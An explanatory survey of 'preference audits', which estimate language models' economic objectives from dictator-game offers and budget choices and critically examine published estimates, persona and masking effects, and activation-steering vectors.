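# Preference audits: inferring the objectives of language models from economic tasks

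## What a preference audit is and how choices reveal an objective

A preference audit examines how a language model settles economic trade-offs. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The auditor gives the model a standard task from economics, such as dividing money, choosing a portfolio or accepting a job offer, and estimates the objective that best explains its choices. The auditor then repeats the task with different wording, on a later version of the model or at a later date, to see whether that objective changes. "Objective" and "preference" describe patterns in the model's choices and don't imply that it has feelings.

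A small audit looks like this. An economist tells a model that the two of them must divide a pot of $510. The model names the share it will give away, and if the economist turns the offer down, the model keeps everything. The model replies with a number between 0 and 1. The economist repeats the request with other sums and slightly different phrasing, writes down the replies, and works out which objective would make them most likely. For offers of up to half the pot, the objective might take this form:

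value = own share − γ × (own share − other's share)

Here γ, the greed aversion, is the value the chooser loses per unit of inequality when they have more. If γ is 0, only the chooser's own money counts, and the best offer is nothing. If γ is above 0.5, an even split is worth more than keeping the whole pot. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Microsoft's Phi 4 (released in December 2024). Its offers clustered around half the pot, and the estimated γ was about 1.5.

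### The name and the purpose

The term comes from footnote 13 of the same paper. Cook and colleagues end by calling for better tools to detect the goals that models implicitly pursue, and the footnote suggests "preference audits", which would put models into familiar economic environments, estimate the goals their behaviour implies, and monitor how those goals shift. Cook and colleagues ran the tasks and made the estimates on ten models that anyone can download, but they only proposed the monitoring. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City published a first version of the paper in November 2025, which its website credits to Cook (2025), and Cook and colleagues reissued it through the Federal Reserve Board in January 2026.

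Language models are worth auditing because instructions leave some preferences unstated. A saver who tells a software agent to invest sensibly has not said how much extra return should make up for how much extra risk. Suppose the agent must choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. Neither is the correct answer, so the agent's default settles a question the saver never considered. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), the source of this example, argues that no one can spell out their preferences in advance for every decision an agent will face. It adds that once many such delegated choices clear in the same market, the model's attitude to risk starts to affect where resources go. Instructions leave similar gaps outside finance. A manager who asks for a work schedule may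 not say how to weigh efficiency against equal treatment, and a doctor who asks for a diagnosis may not say how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed illness.

The evidence suggests that models can't reliably say what they are trying to achieve, though asking them would be easier than inferring it from their choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues used the diagnostic decisions of models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, to infer how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. They then asked the models to state those weights, and every model tested struggled to describe the trade-off that its own decisions implied. People have similar but milder trouble. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of participants conveyed their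 preferences to an AI agent at least as well through their choices as through a written statement.

Preference audits are easy to confuse with research that uses the same games but treats a model as a stand-in for people, which Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) call *Homo silicus*. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, they told GPT-4 to answer as a socialist, a libertarian and so on, and asked whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the people in the original 1986 survey had called that unfair. Research of this kind tries to reproduce human answers, uses personas to get closer to them, and counts it as a failure when a model answers unlike a human. An audit doesn't try to match human answers. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, study models "as economic agents in their own right", so a model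 far more even-handed than any human is a finding about the model. Horton and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the behaviour of the models themselves is not their subject.

### What the auditor sends and what comes back

The text that a model receives is called the prompt. The model reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single letters. For every token it could produce next, it computes a raw score called a logit. Software then converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the highest-scoring token is almost always drawn, and raising the temperature gives other tokens a greater chance. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers, so a single answer reveals little about the model's preferences.

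Auditors often restrict the reply to a single token, such as "A" or "B". If the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are available for download, they can read the logits, the model's raw scores for the two letters, without asking the question repeatedly. The companies behind most commercial models hide these scores or expose only part of them, so auditors of those models ask the same question many times and count how often each letter comes back.

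The auditor also has to record exactly which model they tested. A product name such as GPT-4o covers a series of releases that may behave differently, whereas the identifier "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" refers to one of them. Google can reassign some identifiers to newer models. Buchanan and Foster, for example, used one ending in "latest" to access Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in June 2026, so anyone who repeats their test later may be testing a different model. Most published estimates concern models released between 2024 and early 2026, and none of them can be assumed to apply to a successor without a new test.

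### From choices back to values

Economists describe an objective with a utility function, a rule that assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Nobody observes these numbers in people, so in the 1930s and 1940s Paul Samuelson proposed inferring them from behaviour. Someone who takes an apple when a pear was also on offer reveals a preference for the apple. If all of a person's choices are consistent with one another, some utility function reproduces them, and formal tests check for this consistency.

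In its strict form the idea breaks at the first wobble. A model that picks A nine times and B once, from the same menu, has no ranking that explains all ten answers. The random utility model repairs this by adding noise. Each option's total value is its systematic value *v* plus a random shock, and the chooser takes whichever total is highest at that moment. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one long tail), the probability of choosing option *i* is proportional to exp(*v*ᵢ/λ):

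P(i) = exp(vᵢ/λ) / [sum of exp(vⱼ/λ) over all options j]

The parameter λ is the choice noise. It says how strongly randomness, as against value, drives the choice.

Suppose a menu's option A gives the model and another party 60 cents each, and option B gives them 50 cents each. Neither option involves inequality, so their values in dollars are 0.6 and 0.5. If λ is 0.1, exp(6) is about 403 and exp(5) is about 148, so A's share of the choices is 403/551, or 73%. That share rises above 99% if λ is 0.02 and drops to 52% if λ is 1. At 52%, the choices look nearly random even though the values have not changed.

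An audit runs this calculation backwards. If 73 of 100 answers are for A, the odds are 73 to 27. Their natural logarithm is almost exactly 1, so the value gap between A and B equals one unit of noise. The auditor learns only the size of the gap relative to the noise, because values of 6 and 5 with λ at 1 would produce the same 73% as values of 1.6 and 1.5 with λ at 0.1. The auditor therefore has to fix the scale by convention. Yamin and colleagues set the noise to 1 and report only ratios, such as the weight of a missed illness relative to a false alarm. Cook and colleagues instead give the chooser's own share a weight of one, so everything else is measured in shares of the pot.

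With that second convention, the gap between A and B is 0.1, so λ must also be 0.1. We can then infer the greed aversion, γ, from a menu that pairs option A, which gives each party 60 cents, with an option C that gives the model 70 cents and the other party 50. The value of C is 0.7 − 0.2γ. If the model chooses A 73% of the time, A must again be worth 0.1 more than C, which requires γ to be 1.

Real answers across dozens of menus are never this consistent, so auditors estimate γ and λ by maximum likelihood. For each candidate pair, they compute the probability it gives to each answer the model actually produced and add up the logarithms. The pair with the highest total is the estimate. For the 100 answers on A and B, the total is −58.3 at λ = 0.1, −66.7 at 0.05 and −60.9 at 0.2, so 0.1 fits best of the three. The margin over 0.2 is small. With 100 answers, the 95% range for the true share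 of A is roughly 64% to 82%, which puts the value gap between 0.6 and 1.5 units of noise.

The design of the menus matters more than the number of answers. In the $510 task, every extra tenth of the pot that the chooser keeps adds 0.1 to its own share and 0.2 to the inequality. Options A, B and C varied the two separately, but here they always change together, so no number of replies can separate γ and λ. In the formula as Cook and colleagues print it, a γ of 1.5, a λ of 0.31 and an η of 1.8 predict exactly the same offers as a γ of 2.5, a λ of 0.62 and an η of 4.1, where η is envy aversion, the value lost per unit of inequality when the chooser has less. Phi 4's replies do establish that its greed aversion exceeds 0.5, because the offers gather around an even split, but the estimate of 1.5 is less reliable than its small standard error suggests. Estimation can also fail because the replies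 don't vary. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, so Cook and colleagues could not fit any parameters for it.

When outcomes are uncertain, the model's beliefs are another unknown. Suppose a model declares a patient ill. If it puts the chance of illness at 50%, the choice fits any objective that weights a missed illness more heavily than a false alarm. At 20%, the objective must weight a missed illness more than four times as heavily. The choice is consistent with either, so Yamin and colleagues ask each model for its probability in a separate conversation and use that to estimate its objective.

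The formula for P(i) has the same form as the one that turns logits into probabilities, with temperature in place of λ, and Buchanan and Foster prove that the match is exact. Temperature and λ still differ in practice. The auditor sets the temperature, but the estimated λ also reflects whatever else makes answers vary, including the phrasing of the prompt and a badly chosen utility function.

A preference audit infers a model's objective in the hope of predicting what the model would do in situations nobody has tested. A table of average offers would describe the observed behaviour just as well, but it cannot make such predictions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer goals from behaviour, illustrate this standard argument with an example from Denmark. The country has long taxed new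 cars very heavily, so past data could not show how buyers would respond to a much lower tax. Economists estimated what buyers valued under the existing tax and used those estimates to compute how they would respond to other tax rates.

### Fit, skill and wording

Three questions apply to every audit in the following chapters. Does one objective fit the model's choices? Do the choices reflect a preference or a lack of skill? Does the result hold when the wording changes?

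Researchers usually check fit by estimating the objective from some of the choices and using it to predict the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports this check for seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the held-out choices on average and 89% in the worst case, compared with 50% for random guessing. A single ranking can therefore describe a current model well, at least when the question format stays the same. A good fit is weaker evidence when the formula is flexible enough to match almost any choices. Cook and colleagues concede that their inequality formula can account for essentially any behaviour in the $510 task, whereas a model's answers to job offers can be inconsistent with every possible degree of patience.

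Skill is harder to separate from preference, and doing so requires assumptions beyond the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split any agent into a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into action. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two. An even split may come from a competent pursuit of equality, from a goal of maximum inequality joined to a planner that always picks the worst option, or from a planner that ignores goals and splits everything in half. More data does not help, since all of these predict the same behaviour in every situation. They argue that favouring simple explanations does not help either, because the perverse combinations are about as simple to describe as the sensible one.

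In most audits, that something is the random utility model, which assumes that the chooser pursues its objective and errs only at random. The assumption is reasonable when the task is easy. When the task is hard, errors run in one direction and show up in the estimate as preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that a model may look selfish in a game of several rounds only because it failed to plan ahead. They therefore estimate the errors along with the preferences: how often the model looks only one step ahead, how often it repeats its last move, and how often it answers without regard to value. This guards only against the errors they include, and each added parameter adds another possible explanation of the data, which is the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

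Fish and colleagues address skill more directly by testing it separately. Their litmus score measures how a model resolves a trade-off, such as efficiency against equality in assigning work. Their reliability score measures noise, based on how consistently the model resolves that trade-off. For the competency score, they run the same or a very similar task with one explicit goal, such as efficiency alone. If a model cannot produce an efficient allocation when told to, an inefficient allocation is not evidence that it prefers equality. Among the models they tested, released between May 2024 and November 2025, the newer ones generally scored higher on both reliability and competency, so confusion is becoming a less likely explanation for odd choices. The competency test assumes that a model pursues the goal it is given. Buchanan and Foster also stress that a model can reason well and still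 choose in ways that reveal no stable objective.

Early evidence on whether wording affects the results is mixed. Fish and colleagues ran their test of patience with 36 variants of the prompt and found little effect on the score. Cook and colleagues retold the division of a pot as a currency trade with the same payoffs, a technique called masking, and most models moved towards keeping everything. Part of the reason may be that models recognise the textbook version, since some cited the academic literature when explaining their offers. But trading currency with an institutional buyer is also a different social situation from sharing a pot with another person, and a human might well be less generous there too. Either way, an auditor who has used only one wording cannot tell how much of the estimate comes from the model and how much from the prompt. Similarly, a shift between two versions of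 a model counts as drift only if it is larger than sampling noise and ordinary rewording would produce.

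## Dividing money with a passive recipient: the dictator game

Economists use the dictator game to see whether people give money away when nothing obliges them to. One player, the dictator, receives a sum and decides how much of it to hand to a second player, who has no power over the outcome. A dictator who cares only about their own money hands over nothing. People give about 28% of the sum on average, according to a meta-analysis that *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) uses as its human baseline.

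The $510 task described earlier is a version of this game. The recipient can refuse the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot, so the risk of refusal is no reason to offer more. In the better-known ultimatum game, a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

Cook and colleagues gave the game to ten open-weight models released between May 2024 and June 2025. These were Mistral v0.3, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, Microsoft's Phi 4 and its two "Reasoning" variants, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered about 120 times.

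As a control, most of the models also played what the paper calls the pie game, in which the first player divides the pot between two accounts and the second player picks which one to take. A selfish second player takes the larger account, so the first player does best by making them equal, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. An even split is therefore both fair and in the first player's interest, and average offers were close to it, between about 0.45 and 0.60 of the pot.

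Comparing the two games is most informative for Gemma 3, which offered about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game. It evidently responds to the difference in the rules. OLMo 2 offered about half in both, which could reflect a preference for equality or a tendency to answer 0.5 to any question about dividing something.

### Participant, player or adviser

The auditors posed the question from three perspectives. In the participant version, the pot "must be divided between us", so the money the model gives up goes to the user. In the second version, the model is told that it is Player A, bargaining with Player B. In the third, it only advises Player A. The auditors also varied the size of the pot and asked for a written justification in some prompts.

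They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each of these changes moves the average offer. Pot size had almost no effect and asking for reasons had little effect, but perspective had a large effect for some models. The offers below are the regression's averages for prompts that did not ask for reasons. The remaining columns describe the estimated objective.

| Model | Offer as adviser | Offer as participant | Offer as Player A | γ | η | λ | Average offer implied by γ, η and λ |
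|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none | none | none | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
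| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Scout advised Player A to offer about 1% of the pot, but offered about 45% when it was a player itself. Cook and colleagues conclude that a model's role may strongly influence its behaviour. However, the adviser prompt in their appendix also includes the statement that "Player A's objective is to get the highest possible number of points", while the other two versions don't specify an objective. Scout may have been following that instruction, in which case its advice is weak evidence of how it would treat other people's money by default.

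The adviser version is more useful as a test of skill, much like the competency score of Fish and colleagues. Scout, Maverick and the two Mistral Small models found the selfish answer when the objective was spelled out, so confusion about the game is unlikely to explain why Scout offered 45% as a player. Even with the objective spelled out, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 recommended slightly more than half, and Mistral v0.3 recommended 44%. These three models may not have worked out what the rules reward, so the even splits they offered as players are much weaker evidence of a preference for equality.

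In the participant version, where the user receives the money, both Mistral Small models gave the user considerably less than they gave an anonymous Player B. Cook and colleagues suspect that models split evenly to please whoever is asking, but if that were the only reason, models should be most generous to the user.

Other researchers have found similar offers in other models. Einwiller and colleagues gave ten neutral wordings of the game to eight models released between late 2023 and spring 2025, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Most typically kept half. When the models departed from an even split, they tended to give away more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 frequently gave away most of the money. Small changes could affect the offers. Gemini gave away far more when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". In *Benchmarking large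 language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the game on twelve open-weight models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 2. None reliably came within five percentage points of the human average, which is to give away 28%.

### From offers to an inferred objective

The formula given earlier covered offers of up to half the pot. The full version, which Cook and colleagues take from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, also covers larger ones. If *p* is the share of the pot offered, the value of the offer is

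v(p) = (1 − p) − γ × max(1 − 2p, 0) − η × max(2p − 1, 0)

The added third term applies when the dictator ends up with less than the recipient. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time.

Suppose a dictator who is offering less than half adds one cent to the offer. This costs the dictator one cent and narrows the gap between the players by two, which is worth 2γ cents, so the extra cent is worth giving only if γ exceeds 0.5. The same holds for every cent up to the midpoint, so a dictator with γ above 0.5 splits the money evenly and one with γ below 0.5 gives nothing. Past the midpoint, each cent given costs the dictator 1 + 2η cents, so a dictator who dislikes being behind stops at an even split. Under this formula, an offer of 30% is never the best choice, except when γ is exactly 0.5 and all offers up to half tie, so it has to come from the noise.

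The paper reports its estimates as natural logarithms, so Maverick's greed-aversion estimate of −1.755 corresponds to γ = exp(−1.755) ≈ 0.17. Keeping everything therefore has a utility of 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Dividing the difference of 0.33 by Maverick's choice noise, λ = 0.38, gives 0.87. Since exp(0.87) ≈ 2.4, Maverick is about 2.4 times as likely to offer nothing as to offer half under the fitted model.

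For Scout, γ is exp(0.95), or 2.6. Keeping everything is worth 1 − 2.6 = −1.6, and an even split is again worth 0.5. The gap of 2.1 is about 8.3 units of Scout's noise, which implies odds of roughly 3,800 to 1 that Scout gives half rather than nothing.

### What the estimates rest on

Odds of 3,800 to 1 cannot describe all of Scout's answers, because about a third of them were adviser answers near zero. The estimation must have left those out. Cook and colleagues write that the experiment puts the model in the role of Player A, but they don't list which prompts they pooled. The parameters help to show which ones they used, because a maximum-likelihood fit of this formula predicts an average offer equal to the average in the data, apart from rounding to tenths of the pot.

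For Mistral Small 3.1, the published parameters imply an average offer of 0.43, which matches the 0.44 it offered as Player A but is far from the 0.16 it offered as a participant and from its average of about 0.20 across all three perspectives. Most of the other models show the same pattern, so the estimates appear to describe only the wording that contains "You are Player A". The exception is Maverick, whose implied average of 0.21 fits its participant offers and not the 0.02 it offered as Player A. Either Maverick's estimate comes from a different prompt or the labels of the two versions were swapped somewhere in the paper. In both cases, the γ of 1.5 for Mistral Small 3.1 is an incomplete measure of how even-handed the model is, because it leaves out the version in which the model offered 0.16.

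The offers also cannot separate γ from λ, as noted earlier, and the full formula shows that η is caught in the same problem. The dictator's own share always equals one half, plus half of any lead over the recipient, minus half of any deficit. Substituting this into the formula gives

v = ½ − (γ − ½) × lead − (η + ½) × deficit

The choice probabilities depend on v divided by λ, so the offers determine only (γ − ½)/λ and (η + ½)/λ, which isn't enough to identify all three parameters. With η and λ adjusted to match, a γ of 0.8 would fit Phi 4's offers practically as well as the published value of 1.5. Under both sets of values, an offer of half is about 23 times as likely as an offer of nothing.

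Envy aversion is even harder to estimate, because η affects only offers above half and most models rarely made them. Cook and colleagues describe Maverick as the most envy-averse model, with an η of 3.3. But the fitted values imply that fewer than 2% of Maverick's offers exceed half, which is about two offers even if all 120 answers went into the estimate. A dictator who cares only about money would also avoid giving away more than half, so the lack of such offers is weak evidence of envy aversion.

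More than a third of OLMo 2's fitted offers exceed half. A dislike of inequality gives no reason to hand over 70%, because that creates a new inequality in the other direction, so the formula can account for these offers only as noise around an even split. Simple generosity would also explain them. The formula would have the same difficulty with the Grok, Gemini and Llama models that gave away most of the money in the experiments of Einwiller and colleagues.

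The formula can also miss the shape of the answers. When γ and η are positive, it predicts offers with a single peak. With Maverick's fitted values, it predicts 24% of offers at zero, 17% at a fifth of the pot and 10% at half. But according to Cook and colleagues, the Llama 4 models tend to alternate between offers near zero and offers near half. These two clusters suggest that the model switches between two answers, perhaps depending on how it reads the prompt. A single objective fitted to both clusters predicts a gradual decline between them and so doesn't describe either answer.

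Gemma 3 has no estimate because it always offered zero. Zero is the best offer for any greed aversion γ below 0.5, and a long run of zeros becomes more likely as the noise λ shrinks. Maximum likelihood estimation therefore keeps lowering λ towards zero without reaching a best value. Gemma 3's answers show only that its γ is below 0.5, since a γ of 0.4 would fit them as well as a γ of 0. They don't support Cook and colleagues' inference that its greed aversion must be very low.

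### The comparison with people

Cook and colleagues report that every model they fitted except Maverick is notably more averse to inequality than people are. Their human benchmark comes from *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), which combined 85 estimates from 26 articles. The average estimate was 0.43 for aversion to having less than others and 0.29 for aversion to having more.

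The two papers use the same Greek letters in opposite ways. Nunnari and Pozzi follow Fehr and Schmidt in writing α for the dislike of being behind, while Cook and colleagues use it for the dislike of being ahead. Yet Cook and colleagues compare their α with a human value of exp(−0.86), or 0.42, which is evidently the human average for envy. Their other human value, exp(−0.71) or 0.49, matches neither average. The right benchmark for γ is 0.29, or 0.33 in the larger version of the study, published in December 2022 as *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*.

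Correcting the mismatch makes the models look even less like people, since their γ values run from 1.5 to 3.7, excluding Maverick. But those magnitudes depend on a noise level that the offers cannot determine. It is safer to compare the values with the 0.5 threshold, since eight of the nine fitted models are above it and the human average is below it. Many individual people are above it too. When Fehr and Schmidt matched their formula to earlier experiments in 1999, they assigned 40% of the population a value of 0.6, which implies an even split. A single model that always offers half therefore behaves like many individual people, although it would be unusual for everyone in a group to do so.

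A γ above 1 also implies that someone would destroy their own money just to reduce their lead. This odd implication led Fehr and Schmidt to rule out such values for people. A model with a γ of 1.5, for example, should prefer 50 cents for itself and 40 for the other party over 60 for itself and 40 for the other party. The dictator game never offers this choice. Adding it would test the estimates directly and help to separate γ from λ.

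### Acceptance and the published literature

When asked for reasons, models often mentioned fairness. They also mentioned the chance that the other player would accept, which should not matter in this game because the dictator keeps the whole pot after a refusal. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by noting that offers "around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 made the same mistake while reasoning toward a very low offer, writing "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing".

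Both answers treat the task as an ultimatum game, but Cook and colleagues assume in their estimate that the dictator expects every offer to be accepted. If Phi 4 raised its offer to avoid a refusal, the formula would count this caution as greed aversion.

Phi 4's answer may also reflect its training on text about these experiments, which is a second confound. A model that recognises the game might repeat a published result instead of making its own choice. If Phi 4 did this when it offered 40%, it probably repeated a result from the wrong experiment, because the human averages that Bin Tareaf collected from meta-analyses are 40% for ultimatum offers and 28% for dictator giving. An offer of half provides no similar evidence of recall, because human dictators often choose an even split too.

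A model's citing the literature doesn't prove that the literature produced its offer. Average offers were about the same whether or not the prompt asked for reasons. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models reproduce human experiments, also checks whether models recognise them. In the trust game, where one player sends money and hopes that the other returns some, both models tested for recognition usually identified the experiment but failed to reproduce the human results. In another study, GPT-OSS-120b reproduced the results but couldn't name their source. Recognising an experiment and behaving like its participants are thus separate abilities. Recognition could still shift an offer in some other direction, so auditors have good reason to try to remove it.

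### Personas

Cook and colleagues tried three ways to change the models' offers. The first was to give the model a persona, a description of a person whose point of view it should adopt. They drew 60 personas from a collection of synthetic profiles that the chip maker NVIDIA built to resemble the US population. One was Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas whose profile mentions "an occasional competitive streak". They put the profile in the system message (the standing instructions that precede the user's text) in some prompts and in the user's message in others. Each of the seven models in this test gave about 25,000 answers.

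Persona and its placement in the prompt together explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for the other six models. Part of Gemma 3's figure is due to placement, because moving the same profile from one part of the prompt to the other changed its average offer by almost 0.19. Gemma 3's offers also rose above zero once it had a persona, though they usually remained below those of other models.

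Giving the other models a persona changed their explanations more than their offers. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and justified it by appealing to professional judgement.

These profiles include where people live and what they do for a living, but not how they feel about sharing. Personas that name the trait work better, at least for selfishness. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a single word in the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from July 2024. It gave 46% without a persona, 49% as a generous decision-maker and 22% as a selfish one. If the model already considers an even split generous, the generous persona could raise its giving only slightly. Emotional cues can also shift giving. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave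 more when the researchers induced sadness than with a neutral prompt.

### Retelling the game as a trade

The second method was the masking mentioned earlier. In the foreign-exchange version, a trader holds a position in euros and dollars worth, say, $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of *p*. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − p) × $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells the position at its full market price. The discount replaces the gift, and the trader earns most by setting it to zero. In other versions, someone sells leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance, or a landlord decides whether to reduce the rent.

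Most models moved towards zero in the foreign-exchange version. OLMo 2, which offered about half in the original game, gave a discount of roughly 10% or less. Both Llama 4 models fell to zero in this version and in the yen versions. But Phi 4 still gave away about 53% in the yen versions, and Gemma 3 rose from zero to about 13% in the landlord versions. In one of the landlord prompts, a tenant asks how large a reduction to expect. The answer is a prediction about a landlord, so it can't show how the model itself would divide money.

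Cook and colleagues offer two explanations for the move towards zero. The first is that masking steers the models away from the academic literature, as their written reasoning suggests. The second is that the masked versions put more social distance between the parties, which makes people less generous too. The yen prompts provide a small test of social distance, because they differ only in whether the buyer is the seller's best friend or an acquaintance. For all five models tested, the two discounts were within about two percentage points of each other. This result doesn't support the second explanation, though the prompts cover only a narrow range of social distance.

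A third possibility is that the masked game is a different moral situation. In the dictator game, a pot "must be divided" and neither player has earned it. In the masked game, the trader already owns the currency, and the buyer has no claim to a discount. Someone could believe in sharing a windfall equally and also see no reason to give $50,000 to a financial institution. Their offer would fall from half to nothing between the two versions, though their principles stayed the same. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews evidence that people's views on how to divide money depend on merit, luck and equality of opportunity.

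The inequality formula contains only the two payoffs, so it can't account for a difference in offers between the two versions. If γ is a stable property of a model, it should be the same in both. The masking results therefore count against using a single γ to describe these models in general. The low offers may reflect the new context, just as the high offers reflected the textbook one, so the results don't show that the models are secretly selfish.

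Bin Tareaf provides evidence that content affects models' behaviour more than presentation does. Some changes in the study only presented the same information differently, for example by listing two actions in the opposite order. Others changed the information itself, for example by relabelling the actions as acting fairly and exploiting. In the games that allowed a statistical test, changes of presentation shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content did so in 56 of 111. By this standard, turning a shared pot into a currency trade is a change of content.

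The dictator game seems especially sensitive to such changes. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven tasks, keeping the payoffs the same. They learned a rule for how a model responds to the payoffs in some versions, used it to predict the model's choices in another, and compared its predictions with those of a rule learned in that other version. On a scale where 0 means that the two rules are interchangeable and 1 that they have nothing in common, the average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and 0.53 for the dictator game. The models were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, released in 2024 and 2025. Asking them to reason step by step made no real difference in the dictator game. The scale is a worst-case measure, so 0.53 does not mean that offers changed by half the pot. Still,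 an auditor who has learned how a model behaves in one story about sharing money should not assume that it will behave the same way in another.

Masking also leaves open whether recognition was the problem. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) disguises the prisoner's dilemma in the expectation that a model that doesn't recognise the game will act less like a textbook player. But in the experiment by Cook and colleagues, the disguise brought most models closer to the textbook answer. A better test would keep ownership and the relationship between the parties fixed, use several disguises, and ask the model in a separate conversation whether it knows the game. If offers differed only where the model knew the game, recognition would be the likely cause. Bin Tareaf asks such a question and also changes the payoffs of familiar games so that the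 well-known answer no longer gives the best payoff, which separates models that follow the incentives from models that repeat what they have read.

### Control vectors

The third method changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network passes to the next as it processes a prompt. A control vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. Adding it to the activations pushes the model's output towards that concept without changing the prompt.

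Cook and colleagues built theirs from pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words. In one pair, the system message told the model that it was "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent", and the foreign-exchange game followed. They recorded the activations at every layer for both prompts and subtracted one set from the other, which isolated the difference between the two descriptions. They used many pairs with different synonyms so that the result would not depend on one phrase. Then they gave the model a new prompt and added the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations as it ran. Positive strengths pushed the model towards self-interest and negative ones towards fairness.

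The vector considerably changed offers in the ordinary dictator game, even though all the prompts used to build it were about currency trading. Strong positive settings brought offers close to zero, and negative ones brought them close to half. Gemma 3, which had never offered anything in the original game, made more equal offers at extreme settings. The effect was slight in the foreign-exchange game itself.

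The transfer from one game to the other is good evidence that these models represent something about fairness that the two games share. It's weaker evidence about their default objective. The vector comes from explicit instructions to be fair or to optimise, so adding it may be another way of giving the same instruction, which a model can follow whatever it would have done by default.

The vector might simply lower numerical answers, which would look like increased selfishness because a more selfish offer in this game is always a smaller number. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components, to find components that differ between generous and selfish prompts, and built a similar vector from them. In the trust game, this vector raised the average amount sent from 16% to 43% of the model's money,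 and reversing its direction lowered the amount to 3%. It barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which also call for a number but don't involve anyone else's welfare.

Auditors can also use vectors to ask whether two preferences share a mechanism. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a direction that shifts how models choose between lotteries. Steering the models along it also changed how patient they were, but only weakly affected how they divided money. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared several ways of steering preferences in Llama 3.3 70B, measuring altruism by which offers the model accepted from someone else. Changing the activations was often more effective than a simple persona, but the advantage shrank when the prompt included worked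 examples of the desired behaviour.

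## Spending a budget: whether any single objective fits the choices

The estimates of greed aversion in the dictator game assume that each model's choices follow one stable objective. Economists can test this assumption before they choose a formula for the objective. They have the chooser spend a budget many times at different prices, then check whether one sensible utility function could explain all the purchases. If none can, the parameters of a fitted objective mean little.

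### When purchases contradict each other

Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each day on two goods, A and B. On Monday, A costs $1 and B costs $2, and the shopper buys five units of B and no A. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys five units of A and no B.

On Monday, the shopper bought five units of B even though five units of A would have cost only $5, which suggests a preference for the five units of B. On Tuesday, the shopper bought five units of A even though five units of B would have cost only $5, which suggests the opposite preference. If the shopper likes having more rather than less, no ranking of bundles explains both purchases.

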